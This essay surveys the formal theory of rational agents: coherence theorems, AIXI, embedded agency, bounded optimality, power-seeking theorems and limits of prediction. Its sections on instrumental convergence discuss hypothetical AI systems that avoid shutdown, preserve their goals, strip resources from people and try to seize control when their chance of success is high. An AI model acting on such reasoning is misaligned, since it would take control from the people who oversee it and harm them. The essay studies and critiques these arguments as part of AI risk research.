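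Some readers thought Thornley had not justified the title of *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter offered a small theorem of the disputed type, proving that an agent has no circular preferences if it quotes a price for every switch between possible worlds and nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent without circular preferences can still have gaps in its preferences. The commenter then agreed that no theorem derives expected utility maximisation from the avoidance of sure losses without assuming completeness, but thought it unreasonable to expect a plain English summary to list every assumption. Another reader found completeness a reasonable assumption and wanted to see a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences.

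Thornley is right about the logic, but how much it matters for prediction depends on what an agent with gaps does over time. Once the owner of the egg has taken the album, she will always refuse the egg minus a dollar, just as if she preferred the album to it. Her past choices fill in her gaps, so an observer who watched her for long enough could describe her choices with a complete ranking. He could not have known that ranking beforehand, because if she had been offered the album first, she might have ended up with a different ranking. So he cannot work out her untested choices from a few tested ones, as he could with the traveller.

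### Whether capable systems will avoid being exploited

Continuity is also hard to defend with a money pump. An agent breaks the axiom if it will always pay a penny to eliminate a risk of some catastrophe, whether the risk is 1%, one in a billion, or even smaller. It may be spending its money badly, but each penny lowers its risk, so it doesn't face a sure loss.

Even if every violation did open an agent to exploitation, capable agents might still not bother to remove the violations. Suppose a company board has three directors. The first prefers plan X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which are the circular preferences that a money pump exploits. Company boards often vote like this, under commercial pressure that punishes waste, and nobody uses a money pump to drain their funds.

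To money-pump an agent with incoherent preferences, someone has to know those preferences, control the things the agent wants and be able to offer the trades in the right order. People who want to take advantage of a company usually lie to it, threaten it or know more about the market than it does, and even perfectly coherent preferences don't protect against any of that. Making preferences coherent also takes effort. If outcomes can differ in 50 yes-or-no respects, there are about 10^15 possible outcomes to rank, and a developer may get more from spending the same effort on making the system better at accounting.

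The objection is compatible with a weaker forecast. Training and competition push systems towards coherence most strongly where they face the same trade-off often, lose something measurable by being inconsistent, and can easily fix the inconsistency. For example, a trading program that buys and sells the same share at a loss thousands of times a day won't stay in use for a week. But a system that has to weigh an endangered beetle against a bridge may do so only once, and nothing in its history will have made that choice consistent with its others. A later section covers measurements of how coherent language models are in practice.

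### Whether every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher, raised a different difficulty, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For a robot that only twitches, one can define a function that gives one point for every moment at which the robot does what it in fact does, and none otherwise. The robot maximises it perfectly. The agent in the money pump may likewise be maximising utility, if it likes swapping things in that order and is happy to pay three pence for it. Learning that a system maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour, unless one also knows something about what it values. It also doesn't follow that the system has goals in the ordinary sense or will pursue them in the world.

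Shah's critics mostly accept the argument but dispute its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls it technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviours more likely. If an agent cares at all about outcomes and notices that its habits lead to worse ones, it has a reason to change those habits, which moves it towards pursuing goals consistently.

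The length of the description also matters, because calling a system a maximiser is informative to the extent that what it maximises is simpler than what it does. The robot's utility function is a list of everything the robot does, so it is as long as a record of that behaviour, and nobody could have written it in advance. Listing a chess engine's moves in a single 40-move game takes about 200 bits if there are 30 legal moves each time, and the list is useless for the next game. The description "it tries to win" is shorter and covers every game the engine will ever play.

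These replies all depend on how the system came to exist, so they don't rescue the original argument, which was meant to show from rationality alone that a system would have goals. A developer who rewards a program for working software, or a firm that pays for results, selects for systems that bring about outcomes, and neither rewards swapping things in circles for its own sake. One of the commenters who argued with Thornley held roughly that coherence theorems alone cannot establish that AI is dangerous, but that there are plausible arguments of other kinds that it will have goals. That seems right, because the axioms describe how a system with goals would choose, while the case for expecting such systems rests on what people train and buy.

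### AIXI

Even a maximiser with a known utility function needs beliefs. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns everything about its environment from experience and then acts as well as possible given what it has learned. At each step it performs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. At step *k* it chooses

*aₖ* = argmax over *aₖ* of Σ₍*oₖrₖ*₎ … max over *aₘ* of Σ₍*oₘrₘ*₎ [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)),

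where the last sum runs over all programs *q* for which T(*q*, *a*₁…*aₘ*) = *o*₁*r*₁…*oₘrₘ*.

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, the subscripts number the steps, and *m* is the last step that counts. T is a universal computer, one that can run any program. *q* is a program, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program is a guess about the world that takes AIXI's actions as input and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The last sum keeps only the programs whose output agrees with everything AIXI has seen so far and with one imagined future. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. This is a precise form of the advice to prefer simple explanations. The square bracket adds up the reward in that imagined future.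 The rest of the formula works like a chess program's search, taking the best option at each of AIXI's moves and a weighted sum over the world's possible responses. "Argmax" means the first action on the best branch.

AIXI is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is its total reward and whose probabilities come from the lengths of programs. It assumes only that some program could produce its environment. As Leike and Hutter recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour perfectly in the long run and makes few errors along the way.

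AIXI can do this because of three assumptions. The first is unlimited computation, which it needs because there are infinitely many programs to run and no general way to tell whether one that has printed nothing so far ever will. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for up to *t* steps, so each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. With *l* at 100, a very short program by ordinary standards, that is about 10^30 times *t*. The second assumption is a clean boundary between agent and world, which interact only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. The third is a prior, a set of starting weights, over all computable environments.

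### Bad priors

The weights depend on the choice of universal computer, T, so they are not neutral. A program that is short on one computer may be long on another. This choice hardly matters for a system that only predicts, because the data keep arriving whatever it predicts, and a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra errors. The choice matters more for an agent, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

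Leike and Hutter used this difference to construct universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. One works roughly like this. Suppose the prior puts 99.9% of its weight on a world where doing nothing earns 0.1 per step and any other action leads to zero reward for ever. If rewards never exceed 1, AIXI expects at most 0.001 per step from any other action, so it does nothing. Doing nothing also earns 0.1 per step in the ordinary world, so AIXI's observations are the same in both worlds and its beliefs never change. Given those beliefs, it is perfectly rational for AIXI to keep doing nothing for ever.

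The result also weakens the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its rewards across all computable environments, weighted by the same kind of prior, and AIXI gets the maximum score on that measure. Leike and Hutter showed that if the measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior. They argue that this undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI.

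It is fair to call these priors unrealistic, since nobody would build a computer on which "everything except idleness leads to hell" is one of the shortest programs, but excluding them requires a judgement about which computers are natural, and the formalism was supposed to avoid such judgements. The example of the engine secretly set to lose showed that predicting a rational agent requires knowing its goal, and this result shows that it also requires knowing the agent's initial beliefs. Two perfectly rational agents in the same world with the same goal can behave completely differently forever because they started with different expectations.

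### An agent inside the world it models

The assumption of a clean boundary between agent and world fails for every real machine, because an AI system runs on chips that are part of the world, draw power from it and can overheat. AIXI's hypotheses all describe a world connected to it only by a channel, so it cannot represent the possibility that an action will destroy the computer it runs on. It might drop an anvil on its own hardware to find out what reward follows.

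Demski and Scott Garrabrant collected problems of this kind in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, especially one that includes itself. It may also be able to deduce facts about its own decisions, which makes comparing options difficult. Suppose an agent must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and proves in advance that it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. "If I take the $10, I will get nothing" is then true, so the agent takes the $5, which makes the proof correct. AIXI never faces this problem because it treats its own action as an input from outside the world, not as something to predict.

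An obvious fix is to drop the boundary and let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines such an agent, Joint AIXI, to show how this approach fails. Its prior covers whole histories, including actions, but it never learns certain sequences chosen by an adversary, for instance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to a further problem. The prior covers histories whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below with increasingly accurate estimates, and Joint AIXI itself is probably too hard to compute even in that sense. When it acts in an ordinary environment, the resulting history may therefore lie outside what its prior covers.

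AIXI is guaranteed to learn if the true environment is among its hypotheses. Those hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so they don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. This limitation matters for superintelligence because its makers, rivals and copies are also reasoners in the same world.

### Rationality within limits

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, argued in the 1950s that people do not and cannot maximise. They search until they find an option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. A person selling a house sets a price she would accept and takes the first offer above it, because she can't wait indefinitely for the best possible buyer. Simon's theory describes real decision-makers better than expected-utility theory does, but it doesn't specify where the threshold should be or what counts as doing well.

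Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a definition that does, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They moved the question from which action is best to which program is best:

*l*\* = argmax over *l* in L(M) of V(*l*, M, E),

where M is a particular machine, L(M) is the set of programs that it can run, E is the class of environments it will face, and V is the expected utility of running program *l* on machine M in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent is one that runs *l*\*. Its individual decisions may be poor. What makes it optimal is that no other program would do better overall on the same hardware.

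Suppose a machine sorts letters that arrive at one per second. A careful program reads addresses with 99% accuracy but takes two seconds for each, so it gets through half the letters and sorts 49.5 out of every hundred correctly. A quick program is only 90% accurate but takes a tenth of a second, so it gets through all the letters and sorts 90 out of every hundred correctly. The quick program is the better choice for this machine, although it misreads some letters that the careful one would have read correctly.

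Finding the best possible program, *l*\*, is usually hopeless, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it does as well as *l*\* does on the original machine, at least on hard enough problems. This resembles how computer scientists judge algorithms, and an engineer can hope to prove that a program meets the standard.

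Bounded optimality still assumes a utility function and requires a designer to specify the environments. But it does not require unlimited computation, and it treats the agent's program as running on a physical machine, which reduces, but does not solve, the problem of the boundary between agent and environment.

Some predictions about ideal agents also hold for bounded ones. People can still expect a system to achieve a known goal in a domain where it has a strong record, because this prediction doesn't require the system to choose perfectly. They can also expect it to take a better option that is easy to find and that its training has rewarded it for finding. Arguments that capable systems will seek power, which the next section examines, depend more on the systems planning towards outcomes than on their satisfying all four axioms.

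A system can be as rational as its limits allow and still make mistakes that people could foresee, so the prediction that a perfectly rational system makes no such mistakes does not hold for it. The quick sorting program may misread the same old-fashioned handwriting every time, because recognising it would slow down everything else. A postal clerk who watches the machine for a week could predict those errors, so the program is not efficient relative to the clerk, even though no better program exists for that hardware.

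People have to look for such errors again when the hardware changes. If the sorting machine's speed doubles, the careful program can keep up with the letters and sorts 99 in every hundred correctly. It becomes the best choice, and what the clerk learned about the quick program's mistakes no longer applies.

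## What the ideal of rationality predicts about seeking power

An observer who knows a capable system's goal can often predict that the system will achieve it. If she knows only that the system is perfectly rational, meaning that it maximises expected utility, it could be maximising anything. Instrumental convergence is the claim that she can still make some predictions, because most final goals make the same means useful. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

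Bostrom set out the claim in 2012, building on Omohundro's work. The usual list of convergent means includes survival, preserving one's goals, and gaining resources, information and better ways of thinking. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined that an agent told to prove a famous conjecture about prime numbers might turn the whole planet into computers to do it. The philosopher Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many convergent means are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

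### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues turned the claim into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains agents with numerical rewards. Each process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

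The usual approach is to fix a reward function and look for the best policy. Turner and colleagues instead fixed the environment, varied the reward function, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They defined the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V\*(*s*, γ) is the most discounted reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step. A state therefore has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

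Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down permanently, and the other takes it to a junction from which it can move to any of three end states and stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent keeps getting the same reward, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. At the junction the agent can choose the highest of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so the junction has a power of 3/4.

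A patient agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four possible end states, including shutdown, is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three cases out of four. The junction's power is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence, because that value depends on the rewards being spread evenly between 0 and 1. Avoiding shutdown would be optimal in three cases out of four for any continuous distribution, as long as each reward is drawn from it independently. With 999 end states beyond the junction, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 999 cases out of 1,000.

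The agent's patience matters because one that cares only about the next step compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing at the junction, and each is equally likely to be higher.

The theorems don't require rewards to be random. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the three end states are worth 5, 3 and 0, so that shutting down is best. Swapping the 10 with each of the other numbers in turn gives three reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is best. Shutdown gets the 10 in only six of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers. Turner and colleagues use "symmetry" to mean that if the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, every reward function that favours the smaller set has a rearranged partner that favours the larger one. They are counting these rearrangements when they say that "most" reward functions favour the larger set.

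Shutdown is best in a quarter of cases, the same as each of the other three end states. It is usually not the best choice because an agent that chooses it gives up those three. By the same reasoning, a patient robot will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, though it may well pass through.

More power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with two positions, one with a power of 3/4 and the other with a power of 2/3. From the stronger position, an agent can reach both end states available from the weaker one, plus one more. The agent needs the stronger position only when that extra state is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise going there is a detour.

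### Agents that are not optimal

No trained system follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the assumption of optimality and requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable. Roughly, this means that whenever the procedure picks the smaller set of options, rearranging its goals could make it pick the larger set. If *n* different rearrangements always do this, then in at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of all arrangements the procedure is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one. In the shutdown example *n* is 3, so this bound is again three in four.

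They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a maximiser avoids the ghost in four of the six possible orders. An agent that usually picks the best outcome but sometimes picks a worse one also favours survival in four of the six. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two orders and has an even chance in the rest. Even an agent that seeks the worst outcome avoids the ghost in four of the six.

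An agent that picks one of the three outcomes blindly also survives two times in three, so the fraction comes from the number of outcomes and doesn't measure rationality. Competence adds the ability to reach the outcomes at all. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could have sent it elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better and can probably be steered towards many parts of the game. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general, and speculate that sufficiently advanced methods will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most rewards.

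The prediction also depends on whether the agent values final outcomes or the actions themselves. Suppose that, of the five actions available to a player in Montezuma's Revenge, only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the agent values final outcomes, most goals favour climbing down, because survival leads to more outcomes. If it values actions, its favourite could be any of the five, and four of them kill it. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are less worrying for agents that value actions, though such agents would also be less useful.

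### Whether training is like a random draw

A count of reward functions can be used as a forecast only if the goals of real systems are distributed over those functions in roughly the same way. The philosopher Thorstad disputes this step in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He wants to know what will happen given the choices designers make, whereas the theorems describe what would happen if nobody exercised any judgement. Once a system has a particular reward function, it doesn't matter how many rearrangements of its rewards would have made it behave differently. If developers made shutdown the most rewarding option nine times in ten, avoiding it would be optimal one time in ten, even though three in four of the possible rearrangements favour avoiding it.

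Turner and colleagues anticipated the objection. They agreed that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems don't support. In a forum exchange with Jannes Elstner, a critic similarly argued that the theorems describe a collection of possible agents and don't show that any given agent will probably seek power. Elstner agreed about Turner's own work, but thought that an extension by Victoria Krakovna came closer to describing particular trained agents.

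Turner has expressed reservations of his own. In an early follow-up, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he admitted that one of his results was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable, and he softened his earlier wording. In 2022 he argued that a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue its reward. Reward changes the system during training, but the system may pursue something else in new situations. This weakens the forecast considerably, because someone who knew the distribution of rewards still wouldn't know the distribution of goals. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would still produce different goals, much as changing what a person finds rewarding would change their priorities, but they call this speculation.

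Thorstad's cleverest objection is about how to count states. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three end states elsewhere, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland three times out of four. By the logic of the theorems, most agents should now choose to enter Dreamland.

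Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad options. They can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. Or they can accept that agents would go in, in which case the danger is easy to fix. The first answer seems right, but it doesn't rescue the original argument. A defender could add that goals are likely to concern the differences between states in the outside world, while states in Dreamland differ only in their sheep. But that is an argument about which goals training produces, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed not to need one.

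### What remains when the goal is unknown

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and uses decision theory to work out what follows. He finds that such an agent will lean towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its desires. According to Thorstad, it will also lean towards keeping its options open. These leanings can conflict, and in a comment on a draft Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in a given decision. He also asked anyone who disliked his way of distributing the desires to propose a better one.

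None of these leanings is a desire to take over. Disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since there would be fewer people to interact with. Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make the convergence claim trivially true. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful by definition.

The claim that rational agents lean towards preserving their desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has a reason to take the means to it, so it isn't failing at anything it still wants. The standard answer is that an expected-utility maximiser judges the change beforehand, using the goals it has now. A paperclip maximiser can foresee that it will make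 fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them. The two sides seem to use different ideas of rationality, and the second clearly fits the standard model better.

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He models decisions as finite trees of choices and chance events, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utilities don't favour any outcome in advance. If one position offers every gamble over outcomes that another offers, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of gambles extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first. These results apply to survival, provided that a surviving agent could get whatever would happen after its death by doing nothing. They also apply to free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

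Tarsney thinks these results are informative, even though they are mathematically simple. An agent that is sure to prefer the more powerful position will also accept a small enough risk of disaster to reach it.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent eliminate one and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth would prefer A, which gives it a probability of 1 of an outcome it likes, compared with 5/6 from B. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes would prefer B, which gives it a probability of 1/2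 of getting that outcome, compared with 1/3 from A.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Hates one outcome, happy with the rest | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one outcome, indifferent to the rest | 1/3 | 1/2 |

No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both agents' choices. To predict an agent's choice, an observer has to know whether that agent is easy or hard to please, which is already a fact about its goals.

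### Useful means and acceptable means

A system may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goal. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks Bostrom's argument needs much more support where it moves from what would help an agent achieve its goal to what the agent will do. He makes the same case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). A forecast of catastrophe needs a still stronger claim. Most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world, and the forecast requires that systems want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

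*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* describes a gap even earlier in the reasoning. Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and the paper casts doubt on whether the existing accounts can support the frightening conclusions.

An older model suggests that whether a system would take resources from people depends heavily on what else it values. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divided the universe into regions and gave an agent a utility for each, along with resources it could move between them. They proved that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources whenever this helps elsewhere. An agent that cares about the region will do the same if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad replies that this is hardly surprising, and compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans. In their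 example the agent gives each region a weight, and designers could make the human region's weight large enough that the agent would move resources towards people. The reply works within the model, where designers can set the weight directly, but nobody yet knows how to do that for human welfare in a trained system.

Tarsney considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He argues that observers who know nothing about an agent's goals should think it just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the agent may still be more likely than not to choose power. This argument applies only under complete ignorance, and developers know something about a system's goals because they choose its training. Thorstad also cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, though he accepts that whether they are motivated to act on those judgements is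 a separate question.

Precautions can be justified without showing that most AI systems would seize power, just as a bank like the one in Thorstad's example has a vault even though most of its customers would never rob it. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, and a much smaller chance would justify some precautions. The critics have shown that the theorems don't establish such a probability, but this doesn't show that the probability is low.

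### How the capability gap changes the prediction

An agent usually has to give something up to seek power, and how much it will give up depends on its chance of success. Suppose an agent expects to achieve a fraction *b* of what it wants if it leaves people in control. If it tries to take control, it gets everything it wants with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Its expected utility from trying is *p*, so it tries only if *p* is greater than *b*.

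If *b* is 0.6, an agent will leave its opponents alone when they are evenly matched, but not when the gap has grown enough to give it a 90% chance of success, even though its goal hasn't changed. An agent that is easy to please might have a *b* of 0.95 and stay cooperative even with a 90% chance of success. One that gets almost nothing it wants under human control might seek power even when it is very unlikely to succeed. An observer can't calculate *p* as she could in chess, because there are no Elo ratings for contests over control of the world.

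This is why Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so every expected-utility maximiser ranks that position at least as high as any other. There is no need to compare different kinds of power, because absolute power includes them all. If many systems and institutions keep one another in check, as people do now, no agent has a realistic chance of getting close to absolute power. Seeking power is then risky and often means giving up other things, so instrumental convergence predicts much less.

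One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would accept any topping that one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and won't give way, so a power-seeking system threatens people mainly when it wants something they would try to prevent.

An agent's power also depends on what it knows how to do. The policy of buying the winning ticket would win anyone the lottery, but it would be odd to say that everyone therefore has the power to win. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going left leads to two end states that are easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. Going left therefore gives an agent more useful power unless it knows those actions,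 in which case going right is better. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent's power at the start is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it can reach the three easy end states and 5/6 if it can reach all five.

A person watching a more capable system may be in the first agent's position. She would expect a power-seeking system to go left, and if it went right, she might conclude that it wasn't seeking power.

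## The all-knowing agent and the limits of prediction

An agent's power depends partly on what it knows, and the extreme case is an agent that knows everything. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described one in 1814, in a passage that Heninger and Johnson quote. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse it all. To this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as clear as the past.

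An omniscient agent knows the future by definition, but Laplace's intelligence has to work it out. To do so, it must measure the present exactly, know the exact laws of nature, and have unlimited computation, because it has to follow every atom. It must also stand outside the world, or it would have to predict its own calculations too. A superintelligence limited by physics and finite computation has none of these advantages.

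### How fast errors grow

In many systems a small measurement error stays small. An astronomer who is slightly wrong about where a planet is today will be only slightly wrong about where it will be next year. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the starting error is δ₀ and it grows at a rate λ, the error after time *t* is δ₀e^(λ*t*). A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ can therefore predict the system for a time

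T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, better measurements bring only small gains. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely always extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves at constant speed on a flat, frictionless board and bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is at least 5 cm. If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart, they hit its curved edge at slightly different points and bounce off in slightly different directions. The angle between their new paths is at least 2*d*/R, so by the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L*d*/R apart, which is at least 5*d*.

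Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error of 10^−10 m, about the width of an atom, grows 244 million times in 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a player who expects the ball to hit the middle of the next disk can't be sure that it will hit the disk at all. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely lets the player predict about 4.3 more bounces (ln 1000 / ln 5).

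AI Impacts seems to overstate the limit when it concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from positioning the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a ball can have both a position and a velocity, but the uncertainty it requires is tiny for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the position error could be as small as about 10^−17 m, which would make about 22 bounces predictable. Real balls and disks are bumpy at the scale of atoms, so a player's predictions would probably fail well before then. The mistake hardly affects the argument, since making the position error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

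By the same arithmetic, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and a machine with atomic precision can predict about 12. The machine is a million times more precise but can predict less than four times as many bounces.

Heninger and Johnson point out that even after losing track of the ball, people can often predict the statistics of its chaotic motion, such as how often it will hit each disk. Sometimes they can't predict the statistics either, because these change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

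### Testing a ceiling on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces this limit to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. The limit was therefore extrapolated from a model, and Vonich and Hakim tested it with a newer one.

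Researchers used GraphCast, an AI model trained on past weather. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, over longer and longer periods. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and never by less than 77%. For 61 of those starting times, they extended the period used for the adjustments to 32 days. These forecasts had detectable skill for 33 days and were useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days.

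Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state requires knowing the next month's weather. Similarly, someone who watched a pinball bounce 12 times could work backwards to a starting position that reproduces every bounce, but this wouldn't help him predict the next game.

Still, if small disturbances that GraphCast cannot represent ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for a month. Vonich and Hakim therefore suggest that large-scale weather is less sensitive to small-scale errors than meteorologists thought. But the adjustments may also have partly compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. GraphCast's grid points were also about 100 km apart,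 so the result doesn't apply to individual thunderstorms.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that, according to the standard theory, errors in the atmosphere grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones. So λ isn't constant, because a smaller starting error begins at a smaller scale and grows faster. Suppose that halving the starting error adds a day to the forecast, halving it again adds half a day, the next halving adds a quarter of a day, and so on. However many times the forecaster halves the error, she gains less than two days in total. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and it sets a stricter limit than the formula for T suggests.

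AI weather models don't show this effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute its absence to training data too coarse to include small, fast processes. They tested the idea on a simple artificial system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well. Models trained on the full data behaved more like the system itself, with explosive error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

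Four published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps had skill for 9.3 days, but the version that uses one-hour steps had skill for only two. The hourly version also needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, which gives it more chances to go wrong. In the artificial system, however, shorter steps didn't produce the butterfly effect when the fast variables were missing.

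The models seem to learn the average effect of small processes without reproducing the rapid error growth those processes cause. If so, the absence of such growth in GraphCast is weak evidence about the real atmosphere, and the limit of weather forecasting remains uncertain. The experiments also show that more detail doesn't always improve a forecast. Someone with limited computing power who wants to predict next week's air pressure over France may do better by ignoring individual clouds. A system much more capable than people might be better at choosing which details to ignore.

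### A predictor inside the world

Even with perfect measurements, laws and computation, a predictor that is part of the world cannot predict everything. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves this with very little mathematics. He describes a predictor by two functions of *u*, the complete history of the universe. X(*u*) is how someone has set the predictor up, including the question they asked, and Y(*u*) is its answer, yes or no. The predictor can predict a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that

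whenever X(*u*) = *x*, Y(*u*) is "yes" if Γ(*u*) = γ and "no" otherwise.

This definition is generous because it counts correct answers that the predictor reaches by accident. Even so, let Γ be the predictor's own answer, and ask it, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both yes and no would be wrong, so every predictor has something it cannot predict.

This proof does not involve chaos or quantum mechanics. It applies even in a finite universe and to computers more powerful than any people know how to build. Adding a second predictor to handle the questions the first can't answer doesn't help, because the two together form a single predictor, which also has a question it can't answer.

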